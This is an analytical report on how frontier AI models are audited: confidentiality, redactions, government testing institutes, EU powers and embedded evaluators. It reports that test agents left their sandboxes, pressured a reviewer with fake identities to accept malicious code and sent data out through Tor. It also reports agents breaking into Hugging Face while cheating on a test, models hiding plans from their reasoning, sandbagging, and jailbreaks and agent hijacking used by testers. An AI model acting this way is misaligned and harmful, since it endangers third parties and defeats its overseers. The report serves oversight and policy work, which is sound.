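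*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a post by a consultant, compares what Anthropic said publicly and privately about how much AI was speeding up its research. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called that more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator. The gap is fairly small, but a company would prefer not to have it pointed out three weeks before selling shares. Anthropic let METR publish the criticism, which is good evidence that controlling the facts had not given it control over METR's conclusions.

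Even so, METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. She accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should have to rely as little as possible on evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

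Cotra gives three reasons. AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from what they publish, because private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally awkward. Scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards and have less to gain from moving fast, but they currently know too little to take part effectively. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was rigorous or friendly to the company. Cotra admits that evaluators can't publish everything. The report she co-wrote on the Hugging Face attack explains its methods but omits the instructions given to the AI agents that helped with the analysis.

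Her argument is especially strong for the November assessment because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. If the evidence had been a simple measurement, it would have been enough for METR to report it honestly. Other experts are more likely to notice something useful when those who have seen all the evidence still disagree.

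A rough calculation shows how much redacting the evidence can reduce a reader's confidence in an auditor's report. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled the speed of a company's research. An auditor would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. After reading such a report with the evidence redacted, the reader should think there is a 63% chance that the doubling happened. Now suppose the auditor publishes the evidence, and critics would expose three-quarters of mistaken reports but no correct ones. If the report survives their scrutiny, the probability rises to 87%.

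Redactions could also expire. A technique that only Anthropic knew in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later and no longer useful as a roadmap. The contract could set a date, such as 12 months after publication, on which each redaction lapses unless the developer explains why the information is still dangerous or valuable. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. If the two sides recorded a hash of that version now, readers could later confirm that nobody had changed it before its release.

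### A danger that gives away the secret

Suppose an auditor discovers that a developer's best training method also teaches its models to leave their real plans out of their written reasoning. The method is unpublished and gives the company its lead. Explaining the danger fully would reveal the method to every rival, but if the auditor says nothing, customers will keep relying on the written reasoning to catch misbehaviour.

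Customers need to know only that the written reasoning is an unreliable safeguard, but a regulator deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know the cause. Other developers are the most difficult audience. Some may have found the same method and need a warning, but the rest would learn from the warning that the method works.

A confidential report to a regulator deals with the second group. In the EU, the Commission can demand information and access from developers. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of what the Commission learns but still allows authorities to issue warnings. The Commission could also help with the third group by adding a question about this kind of training to a routine questionnaire for all developers, which would reveal much less than a sudden letter on the subject.

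The same report would achieve less in the United States, which has no federal regulator that licenses frontier models. CAISI's staff would have to keep it confidential, but the centre could do little more than advise. California accepts reports of "critical safety incidents" from developers and the public, but a tendency to deceive found in testing may not count until a model has deceived its developer in real use. thezvi, following a suggestion from the journalist Kelsey Piper, proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena could overcome a refusal to disclose, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate, so a developer would have less assurance of secrecy from Congress than from an agency.

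Whoever the auditor reports to, the NDA should explicitly allow the report. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a danger must either break the contract or conceal the danger, and will probably ask a lawyer, who may advise against reporting it.

A second cleared reviewer could help readers who can't see the evidence. METR has done similar work on Anthropic's own reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in the public version. Another organisation could do the same for METR's work. In the case of the hidden plans, it would read the full evidence and say publicly whether it supports the warning and whether the auditor could say more without revealing the method. These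 answers could be a few words long and would tell a rival almost nothing.

In financial auditing, investors see a short opinion and never the auditor's working papers, but government-backed inspectors read a sample of the papers and can punish bad work. A second reviewer of an AI audit who lacked such powers could only confirm or dispute the auditor's finding. Each additional reviewer is also one more person who knows the confidential information. If the developer chooses both the auditor and the second reviewer, their agreement is less reassuring, so an outside body could choose the second reviewer from a list of people who have already passed the developer's security checks.

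Whistleblower laws matter when the developer blocks every other route, but they fit this case badly. US federal law protects people from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But training a model that hides its plans may not violate any law, and the provision does not mention claims for breach of contract. An SEC rule forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from telling the agency about possible securities violations, but it would help only if the company had done something like mislead its investors about the danger.

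California's SB 53 goes further by protecting employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. But it covers a developer's employees who work on such risks, so an outside auditor would probably not qualify. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, can protect contractors and their staff who report breaches of the AI Act. It also allows them to go public if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. An auditor who did so would still have to persuade a court afterwards that the disclosure was protected, and might never work for a developer again.

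It is safer for the contract to set out what the auditor may do when it finds that a safeguard doesn't work but cannot publish the cause. The auditor would tell the developer first and, after perhaps ten working days, could take the full evidence to a regulator and a second reviewer. Whatever the regulator and reviewer decided, the auditor could publish a warning limited to what customers need, such as "Do not rely on this model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour; we cannot publish the cause." The developer could check the warning for secrets but not object to its tone. A rival might still guess something from it, but the developer should have to accept that small loss, because otherwise its customers would depend on a safeguard that it knows doesn't work.

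## How government institutes and developers have arranged testing

The main government testers of frontier AI are UK AISI and CAISI. Neither can legally demand access to a model, so both depend on voluntary agreements with developers. These agreements have covered some of the most capable unreleased models, but governments and developers have published little about their terms.

### The first agreements and joint tests

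At a summit on AI safety hosted by Britain at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several governments and leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement wasn't binding, and it didn't specify what testers would receive, where they would work or for how long. In April 2024, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to access before release.

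The US institute made the promise more specific in August 2024 by signing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's briefing for members of Congress, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements set up a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include the other frontier developers. The institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the agreements without publishing their text.

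The two institutes then jointly tested two models. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institutes examined its biological, hacking and programming abilities and tried to defeat its safeguards. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public, and most of them worked. In December, the institutes reported on OpenAI's o1. It solved 45% of the American testers' 40 hacking challenges, while the best of the earlier models they compared it with solved 35%.

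An auditor can get results like these with black-box access. The institutes published their methods and scores, so other researchers can judge the tests. They said much less about the working conditions, apart from noting that they had limited time.

### The companies' accounts of September 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with the two institutes in September 2025. Both accounts include examples of how the testers used the safety filters and design details they received.

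CAISI found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers combined the weaknesses with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and could then take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought the product's other defences made the weaknesses useless to an attacker. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

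UK AISI concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, it sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI had given it prototype safeguards, models that don't refuse harmful requests, and the reasoning text of the monitor that checks conversations for danger. Anthropic provided versions of its models ranging from fully protected to unprotected, along with the scores its filters gave individual messages. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after the testers found one attack, because patching only that attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

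These are good examples of the benefits of access, but the developers chose them. Outsiders can't tell whether the institutes also asked for something and didn't get it, or found a problem that a developer declined to fix.

OpenAI has been more open about its terms for private testers, and published excerpts from the contracts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). They treat an unreleased model's outputs, and anything a tester discovers by using the model, as confidential. The tester must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, which helps explain why the public usually learns about such terms from the developer. OpenAI mentions its work with CAISI and UK AISI in the same post, but doesn't say whether any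 of these terms apply to either.

### American changes in 2026

In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, identifies the earlier agreements as those made with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. NIST did not announce which clauses changed.

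According to the announcement, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in the government may take part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models. For comparison, Hurel and colleagues report that UK AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, though one model can go through several evaluations.

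A month later, President Trump created a second route into government testing with an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order concerns models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", who also get it early. The order rules out using this process as a licensing system.

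The order names several safeguards: confidentiality, cybersecurity, protection against insiders, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. Officials had 60 days to work out the details. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that under the resulting framework, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who had access. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review.

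The location of those environments matters a lot to the developer. If the models stay on the company's own servers, the rule mainly sets a security standard. If the government stores the weights on its own systems, it has received more than most private auditors ask for, and a leak could expose the developer's whole model. The logs could protect the developer if it can read them, but would be less useful to it if only the government can.

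Outsiders can't check either point, because the White House has kept the framework private. According to The Next Web, the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. Forlini (2026) reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement, but the list of trusted partners remained unknown. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

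There are good reasons to classify a test of hacking ability, since the questions could help an attacker, and a developer could train its model to pass them. It is harder to see why the rules on logs, staff and confidentiality should be secret, because publishing them would reveal nothing about the tests. The published rules could also help a smaller developer decide whether to take part, a choice Semafor said could be complicated for companies that had not been briefed.

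CAISI's position became less certain during the year. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Critics told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute findings, while others thought the ties might bring the centre more influence and money.

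### Britain's dependence on American developers

UK AISI has more money than its American counterpart, and it has had early access to important models even though the UK has no leading developers. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

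That September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before America's partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

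UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

In October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name every model, so his statement doesn't show that the institute had regained access to the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the reported request. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident about future access but "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when a country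 relies on others' technology.

Excellent security and good relations with Anthropic would not have guaranteed UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, because none of the safeguards for auditors addresses a request from the developer's own government.

### What is public about each arrangement

In the table below, "not disclosed" means that neither the government nor the developer gave the information when announcing or describing the arrangement. The American framework of August 2026 is unpublished, so its entries come from the executive order and Axios.

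| Arrangement | Depth of access | Place | Personnel | Recording | Duration | Confidentiality | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Testing before and after release; depth not set | Not set | Governments and developers | Not set | Not set | Not set | No binding duty |
| US agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2024 | Major new models before and after release; depth not disclosed | Not disclosed | US institute, in collaboration with UK AISI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agreements unpublished |
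| Joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024 | Questions, tasks and attacks on unreleased models | Not disclosed | Staff of both institutes | Not disclosed | Limited; exact length not disclosed | Not disclosed | Joint reports with methods and scores |
| Anthropic's account, September 2025 | Models with and without safeguards; filter scores and designs | Not disclosed | Teams from both institutes | Not disclosed | Continuing work; working days not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company's summary |
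| OpenAI's account, September 2025 | Models without refusals; prototype safeguards; the monitor's reasoning text | Not disclosed | Teams from both institutes | Not disclosed | UK work since May 2025; working days not disclosed | Not disclosed | Company's summary |
| CAISI agreements, May 2026 | Frequently models with reduced or no safeguards | Can include classified environments | CAISI and evaluators from across government | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agreements unpublished |
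| US framework, August 2026 | Covered models; depth not disclosed | High-security environments | Officials from several agencies | Detailed logs of who has access | Up to 30 days before trusted partners | Required; terms not disclosed | Framework unpublished; benchmarks classified |
| UK AISI's hacking tests, July 2026 | Models with the developers' misuse filters off | UK AISI's research systems | UK AISI staff | Security monitoring and transcripts; developers' own logs not disclosed | Length of access not disclosed | Not disclosed | Incident report |
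| UK AISI's agreements, as described in October 2026 | Models before release; depth not disclosed | Not disclosed | UK AISI staff | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Terms not disclosed |

Public information is most detailed about the kinds of model that testers received and least detailed about recording. Some of the unpublished terms may be sensible, but an evaluator negotiating its first contract can't copy them, and a legislator can't tell which worked.

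### Reasoning text, missing safeguards and white-box access

What a government tester can learn about a model, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, depends on which kind of access the developer provides. Newspapers and companies often describe all of the kinds in the table as "deep".

A version without safeguards answers every question, so the tester can find out what information the model can provide. The model's reasoning text may show whether it considered holding something back, and the design of the filters shows where a dangerous request might get past them. None of these gives the tester the model's activations, which are needed to check whether the model recognized a test without saying so.

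Auditors can learn different things from reasoning text depending on which model wrote it. OpenAI gave UK AISI the reasoning of its safety monitor, which helps show why the monitor missed an attack but not how the tested model chose its answer. According to OpenAI, several private organisations received the tested model's own reasoning during the work on GPT-5.

In the public accounts of these arrangements, neither institute reports white-box access to a closed frontier model. They may have had it in secret, especially in classified tests. UK AISI has the skill to use such access, since it developed the activation-reading tool that researchers later ran inside an enclave. The public record so far supports only the narrower claim that developers trust governments with models that lack safeguards and with the designs of the safeguards.

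Developers have accepted the dangers of sharing both with government testers but have apparently held back activations, which are much harder to misuse. This suggests that the obstacles to white-box access are partly the engineering work and partly the institutes' other priorities. Both institutes concentrated on misuse, and an unprotected model is usually more useful for testing that than a view of the model's internals.

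### What a government tester can offer

A developer worried about rivals has less to fear from a government than from a private evaluator with several clients. CAISI does not sell a model that competes with Claude or ChatGPT. Its staff can hold security clearances and face criminal penalties for leaking trade secrets, and it can arrange access to classified buildings. Few evaluation organisations could provide these safeguards.

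Governments also have knowledge that developers lack. An Anthropic employee without a clearance can't read classified nuclear weapons research, so the company has trouble judging whether a model's answer gives away something dangerous. In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed that the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, had been testing Claude for such information in a top-secret environment, which protected the government's secrets as much as the company's.

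However, classified testing limits what the tester can tell the developer and the public. If a model gives away part of a weapon design, explaining the fault fully to the developer might reveal that the answer was correct. The tester may be able to say only "block questions about this subject", which could make the developer's filter too broad. The public would probably learn nothing. Testers can tell the developer more if a few of its employees have security clearances, and CAISI could publish the number and general subject of its classified tests without revealing what it found.

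### What worries developers about governments

A private auditor can embarrass a developer, but a government can also fine it, sue it or stop it from selling a model. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" across 80 incidents, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawyer advising a developer would want to know whether a transcript given to a government tester could be used in such a case. The article doesn't suggest that California's lawsuit relied on such evidence. Still, a tester that promises confidentiality cannot always guarantee what a court will order or another agency will do.

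The Congressional Research Service notes that the federal government also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and Business Standard describes an earlier block on releasing the company's latest models to any foreign national. Neither reports that a voluntary test led to the restriction. But a developer that expects a bad result to prevent a release has a reason to test privately first, or to give the government the version most likely to pass.

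A government that finds a serious danger arguably ought to act on it, but when testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid the finding by declining the test. A promise never to use test results for enforcement would encourage cooperation, but it would also prevent the agency from using those results to act against a model that was about to cause a disaster. It seems better for the agency to promise only that it won't take enforcement action over minor faults that the developer discloses and fixes, while keeping the right to act on a serious and continuing danger.

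The involvement of security agencies is another worry. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, told its clients that choosing the NSA to lead the evaluation of commercial AI was a significant decision. It also warned that the access framework had implications for their intellectual property, and that companies could come to feel obliged to accept voluntary reviews. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA can still assess the models of companies that stay out of the framework, because Trump ordered the agency to develop its benchmarks regardless.

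An agency that both defends computer systems and breaks into them could use its testing access for other purposes. While testing whether a model can find flaws in software, it might discover some that it would like to exploit. It might also want to keep using a version without safeguards after the test. Three days after the executive order, a separate presidential memorandum directed officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The developer therefore needs a contract that separates testing from use, with different accounts and a closing date for the testing account. The executive order mentions requirements on "use", which could cover this, but nobody outside the process can read them.

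The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems could attract attackers if they hold sensitive details about models. A neutral custodian's logs might attract them too. The simplest precaution is to leave most of the data on the developers' servers.

Disclosure requests probably threaten trade secrets less than developers fear, because freedom-of-information law has exemptions. They may be a greater threat to a developer's reputation. Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing, according to the Associated Press, and a committee that wanted the missing results would want more than a list of test dates. CAISI could avoid much of this pressure by routinely publishing its conclusions and keeping the technical evidence confidential.

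### The UK AISI incident of July 2026

The safeguards discussed so far aim to keep a developer's secrets inside the test site. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different problem from July 2026, when AI agents the institute was testing acted against people and organisations outside the site.

While comparing two simulated computer networks on which it measures hacking ability, UK AISI ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure their full ability, it let the agents use the open internet to download tools and ran the models with the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block help with attacks, off. It says such settings were common in frontier evaluations.

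In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the task and acted on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, but said that several attempts came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on people being careful.

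Both actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents also found accounts and messages that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs weren't independent. UK AISI does not yet know when the agents understood that their actions were real.

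The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, general security monitoring alerted the institute's security staff to data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour, but an agent may have been active for up to three days before the alert. Nobody was running a monitor designed to watch the evaluation itself.

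No agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked UK AISI's other systems. The test site worked as designed, but the design was unsuitable for models this capable. The institute admits it did not revisit its decision on internet access quickly enough as models improved. It now plans to require a justification for internet access, restrict what agents can reach, and monitor runs as they happen.

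A test site therefore has to contain the model as well as protect the secrets. Access that makes an audit more informative can also make the model more dangerous to test, because a filter that hides the model's abilities from the tester may also stop it from attacking third parties. An auditor who asks a developer to switch off the filters should have to show what will replace them. One option is an offline store of approved tools, so that an agent can download programs without reaching the internet. Another is a simulated internet, although a capable model might recognise it and behave differently.

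Holding every test at the developer's offices would not be enough to make testing safe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases in which Anthropic's models reached outside systems from test environments, and similar incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Meta. A developer could reasonably refuse to let an auditor run a dangerous model on an open network, but the auditor has just as much reason to inspect the developer's test site.

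The incident also points to a drawback of hiding queries from developers. A developer that can read what an auditor's agents are doing may notice an attack the auditor has missed, but if it keeps no record, to protect the test questions, only the auditor can raise the alarm. An automatic monitor that looks for traffic to unapproved addresses would be a good compromise, because it can stop an attack without showing the developer the prompts.

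### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack. Under Article 91, the Commission can require providers of general-purpose AI models to hand over the documentation the Act obliges them to keep, and any other information needed to check their compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it requires, and set a deadline.

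If the documents are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

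The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives it much more leverage than any invited auditor has.

The wording on technical means allows more than black-box access, but it does not mention weights or activations. The Commission could argue that a tool for recording activations is an "appropriate technical means", and a developer could reply that the Commission doesn't need one to answer the question at issue. Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission chooses its experts, to implementing acts. Those rules have to settle practical matters that determine whether an evaluation works, such as where the experts work, what they may take away and how long the developer has to answer a question. Enforcement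 began only a few months ago, so there can be little established practice to fill any gaps.

Timing also limits the Commission's powers, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models mostly apply once a provider puts a model on the EU market. It is less clear what the Commission could demand for a model that a company uses only internally or that is still a month from release. The voluntary institutes have often had access before release, when a finding can still change the release.

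### When two governments disagree about access

Suppose the scientific panel warns the Commission about a model on sale in Europe. The Commission appoints three experts, two French and one German, who want to record the model's activations. The developer has a suitable secure room in San Francisco. However, the experts need a version without safeguards, and the US government has just forbidden the developer to give foreigners access to any such version.

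This would extend what the US government has already done. It has blocked one company from releasing models to foreign nationals and asked two to keep theirs from British testers. Neither the secure room nor a remote interface would help, because the US objects to the experts' nationality, not where they work. The developer would therefore have to disobey one of the two governments.

The experts could send their code for the developer's engineers to run, and receive only the results. Like using a mock model, this would suit a planned test better than exploration. The Commission could also appoint an American expert acceptable to both governments, though that would give the US government some influence over a European investigation. If neither option worked, the Commission could test the version with safeguards and treat the missing evidence as a reason for caution, as Brundage and colleagues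 recommend when a company refuses access. That would be hard on a developer that had no choice, but European customers would face the same risk whoever caused the refusal.

A clause that gives auditors access "subject to applicable law" will not resolve such a conflict. Governments would have to agree beforehand on whose experts each will accept and for what kinds of model.

### Audit duties and the need for safeguards

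Illinois will instead require companies to undergo audits from 2028. The auditor under such a law may be a private firm, whose duties come mainly from its contract unless the law adds others. By contrast, when a government evaluates a model itself, its officials and appointed experts are bound by secrecy rules such as Article 78 of the EU AI Act.

A company that volunteers for an audit may want to find faults or earn trust, but one that is legally required to have an audit may prefer the cheapest firm that asks the fewest questions. If the law lets the company choose its auditor, the quality of the audit will depend on who may withdraw an auditor's approval and how precisely the law defines the necessary access, since a duty to be audited does not in itself entitle anyone to look at a model's activations.

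The companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have promised something similar much sooner. The accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a developer's controls are working. At a meeting in December, the signatories agreed to hire one by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for those controls, so the auditors could be hired a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. The accord has no penalties, but lawmakers in Illinois and elsewhere may learn from the auditors' first contracts which terms need to be compulsory.

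A leaked training method is as useful to a rival when it comes from a Commission expert with compelled access as when it comes from an invited auditor. Compulsion may even increase the risk, because regulators can collect the same information from every developer, and a developer can no longer turn down an auditor whose security it doubts. The law therefore has to provide the protections that the developer would otherwise have negotiated, such as secure sites, vetted experts, and a rule against collecting more information than is needed to answer the question.

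Auditors also need more protection when an audit is compelled. A developer that has invited an auditor usually wants the audit to go reasonably well, and its engineers may mention a useful file that nobody asked for. A developer under investigation has reason to answer each question as narrowly as the law allows. The auditor should therefore insist on an index of internal tests, a hash of the deployed model and a record of every request. These are close to essential when the developer is uncooperative, and helpful even when it cooperates.

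Some of the developer's safeguards become harder to justify when the law requires it to admit an auditor. A company that grants access voluntarily can demand a veto over publication in return. If access is required, the company can still ask to redact a training method, but it can no longer offer access in exchange for control over the conclusions.

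## Independent evaluators working inside the companies

Unlike the European Commission, private evaluators can't force a developer to let them in, and few can offer the security clearances of a government institute. Until 2026, they mostly tested models from outside the companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting small teams of embedded evaluators, but the two companies gave them very different access.

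### OpenAI's earlier testing

In November 2025, OpenAI described three kinds of outside testing. Some organisations ran their own tests on early versions of a model, others reviewed OpenAI's methods, and individual experts tried a model on problems from their own fields. Testers normally got a version that was public or ready for release, and OpenAI gave them more access when it judged that a test required it. For example, several organisations could read a model's chain of thought directly, which helped them look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). OpenAI said it provided this access under security controls but did not describe them.

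Reviews of methods let a developer use outside expertise while giving little access to a model. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI fine-tuned it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the leading companies could have repeated the experiment, so OpenAI sent reviewers its results and details of its method. The reviewers recommended changes over several weeks, and OpenAI published which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers could catch a mistake in the method, but they had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiment as described.

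Outside testers still had very little time in 2026. SecureBio agreed to examine OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for five business days before its public release and got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed that the AEF-1 standard says evaluators often need at least 20.

### The inquiry after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Ordinary testing could not explain the attack, and the best evidence of the agents' reasons was in OpenAI's own transcripts. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research study the transcripts at its offices. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026).

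The three researchers' planned two days on site grew to six, but that still gave them only 18 working days between them, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. They wrote in their report that such agents have much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt, quoted in Mother Jones, later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

The researchers got the fuller transcripts only on the last of three visits, which was particularly awkward for this method. An AI agent can read thousands of new transcripts overnight, but a person still has to check its conclusions against the originals. If the new material contradicts an earlier finding, the researchers have to work out whether the agent misread the first set or the first set was incomplete. They could do this much better with a week left than on the final visit.

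According to Reuters, OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and the researchers revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading the company's comments. They praised the access OpenAI ultimately gave them, but their worry about deterring future invitations influenced how they wrote the report.

The worry was reasonable, because no law required OpenAI to give the researchers access. It also makes the changes to emphasis more important than they sound. A report that opens with the company's failures and one that opens with its cooperation can contain the same facts but leave readers with different impressions. The researchers could have dealt with this by publishing the draft OpenAI first saw, with the same redactions, next to the final version.

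### METR's earlier work with Anthropic

METR had worked with Anthropic for a year before the company gave it employee-like access. To review Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. When METR (2026) reviewed the next report in March 2026, Anthropic let it publicly judge the company's redactions, seven months before making this a formal right.

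Later that month, METR published the results of a test in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents. The staff member found several new vulnerabilities.

METR also ran an exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. METR tested their internal models, read the models' chains of thought and gave each company a private report. METR says the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over it. It also says the exercise involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations.

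From this history, Anthropic could see whether METR kept secrets, understood what it read and reported fairly, which no background check could have shown. METR could also see whether Anthropic accepted criticism. This record is better evidence than a signed promise, although a year of good behaviour with limited information doesn't guarantee good behaviour with much more.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

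The new arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

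Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits, according to Reuters. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly. Tom's Guide reported that METR was already investigating cases in which Claude models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, so the right to publish on incidents was immediately useful. METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating was a separate project with broader redaction rights.

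The first two exclusions are easy to justify but could still obstruct an audit. Without customer data, METR cannot read the conversations in which real users tried to misuse a model. Anthropic could run METR's searches itself and return only summary figures, such as the number of users who asked for help with a cyberattack and the share of them the model refused.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. A company could abuse it by copying a lawyer into every awkward discussion about safety. But American law generally protects only the communications, not the facts discussed in them. If engineers email a lawyer that a monitor failed 30 tests, METR may not have access to the email, but it should still be able to see the test results.

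Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners in the largest banks. Examiners and evaluators are most alike in their daily work, since both can follow a problem for months and talk to the people responsible. But regulators can punish a bank, and the bank cannot ask the examiners to leave, whereas METR can only publish what it finds and remains at Anthropic by invitation.

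### Three tiers of access

METR has the highest of three access tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. Those in the third also get employee-like access and have similar publication rights.

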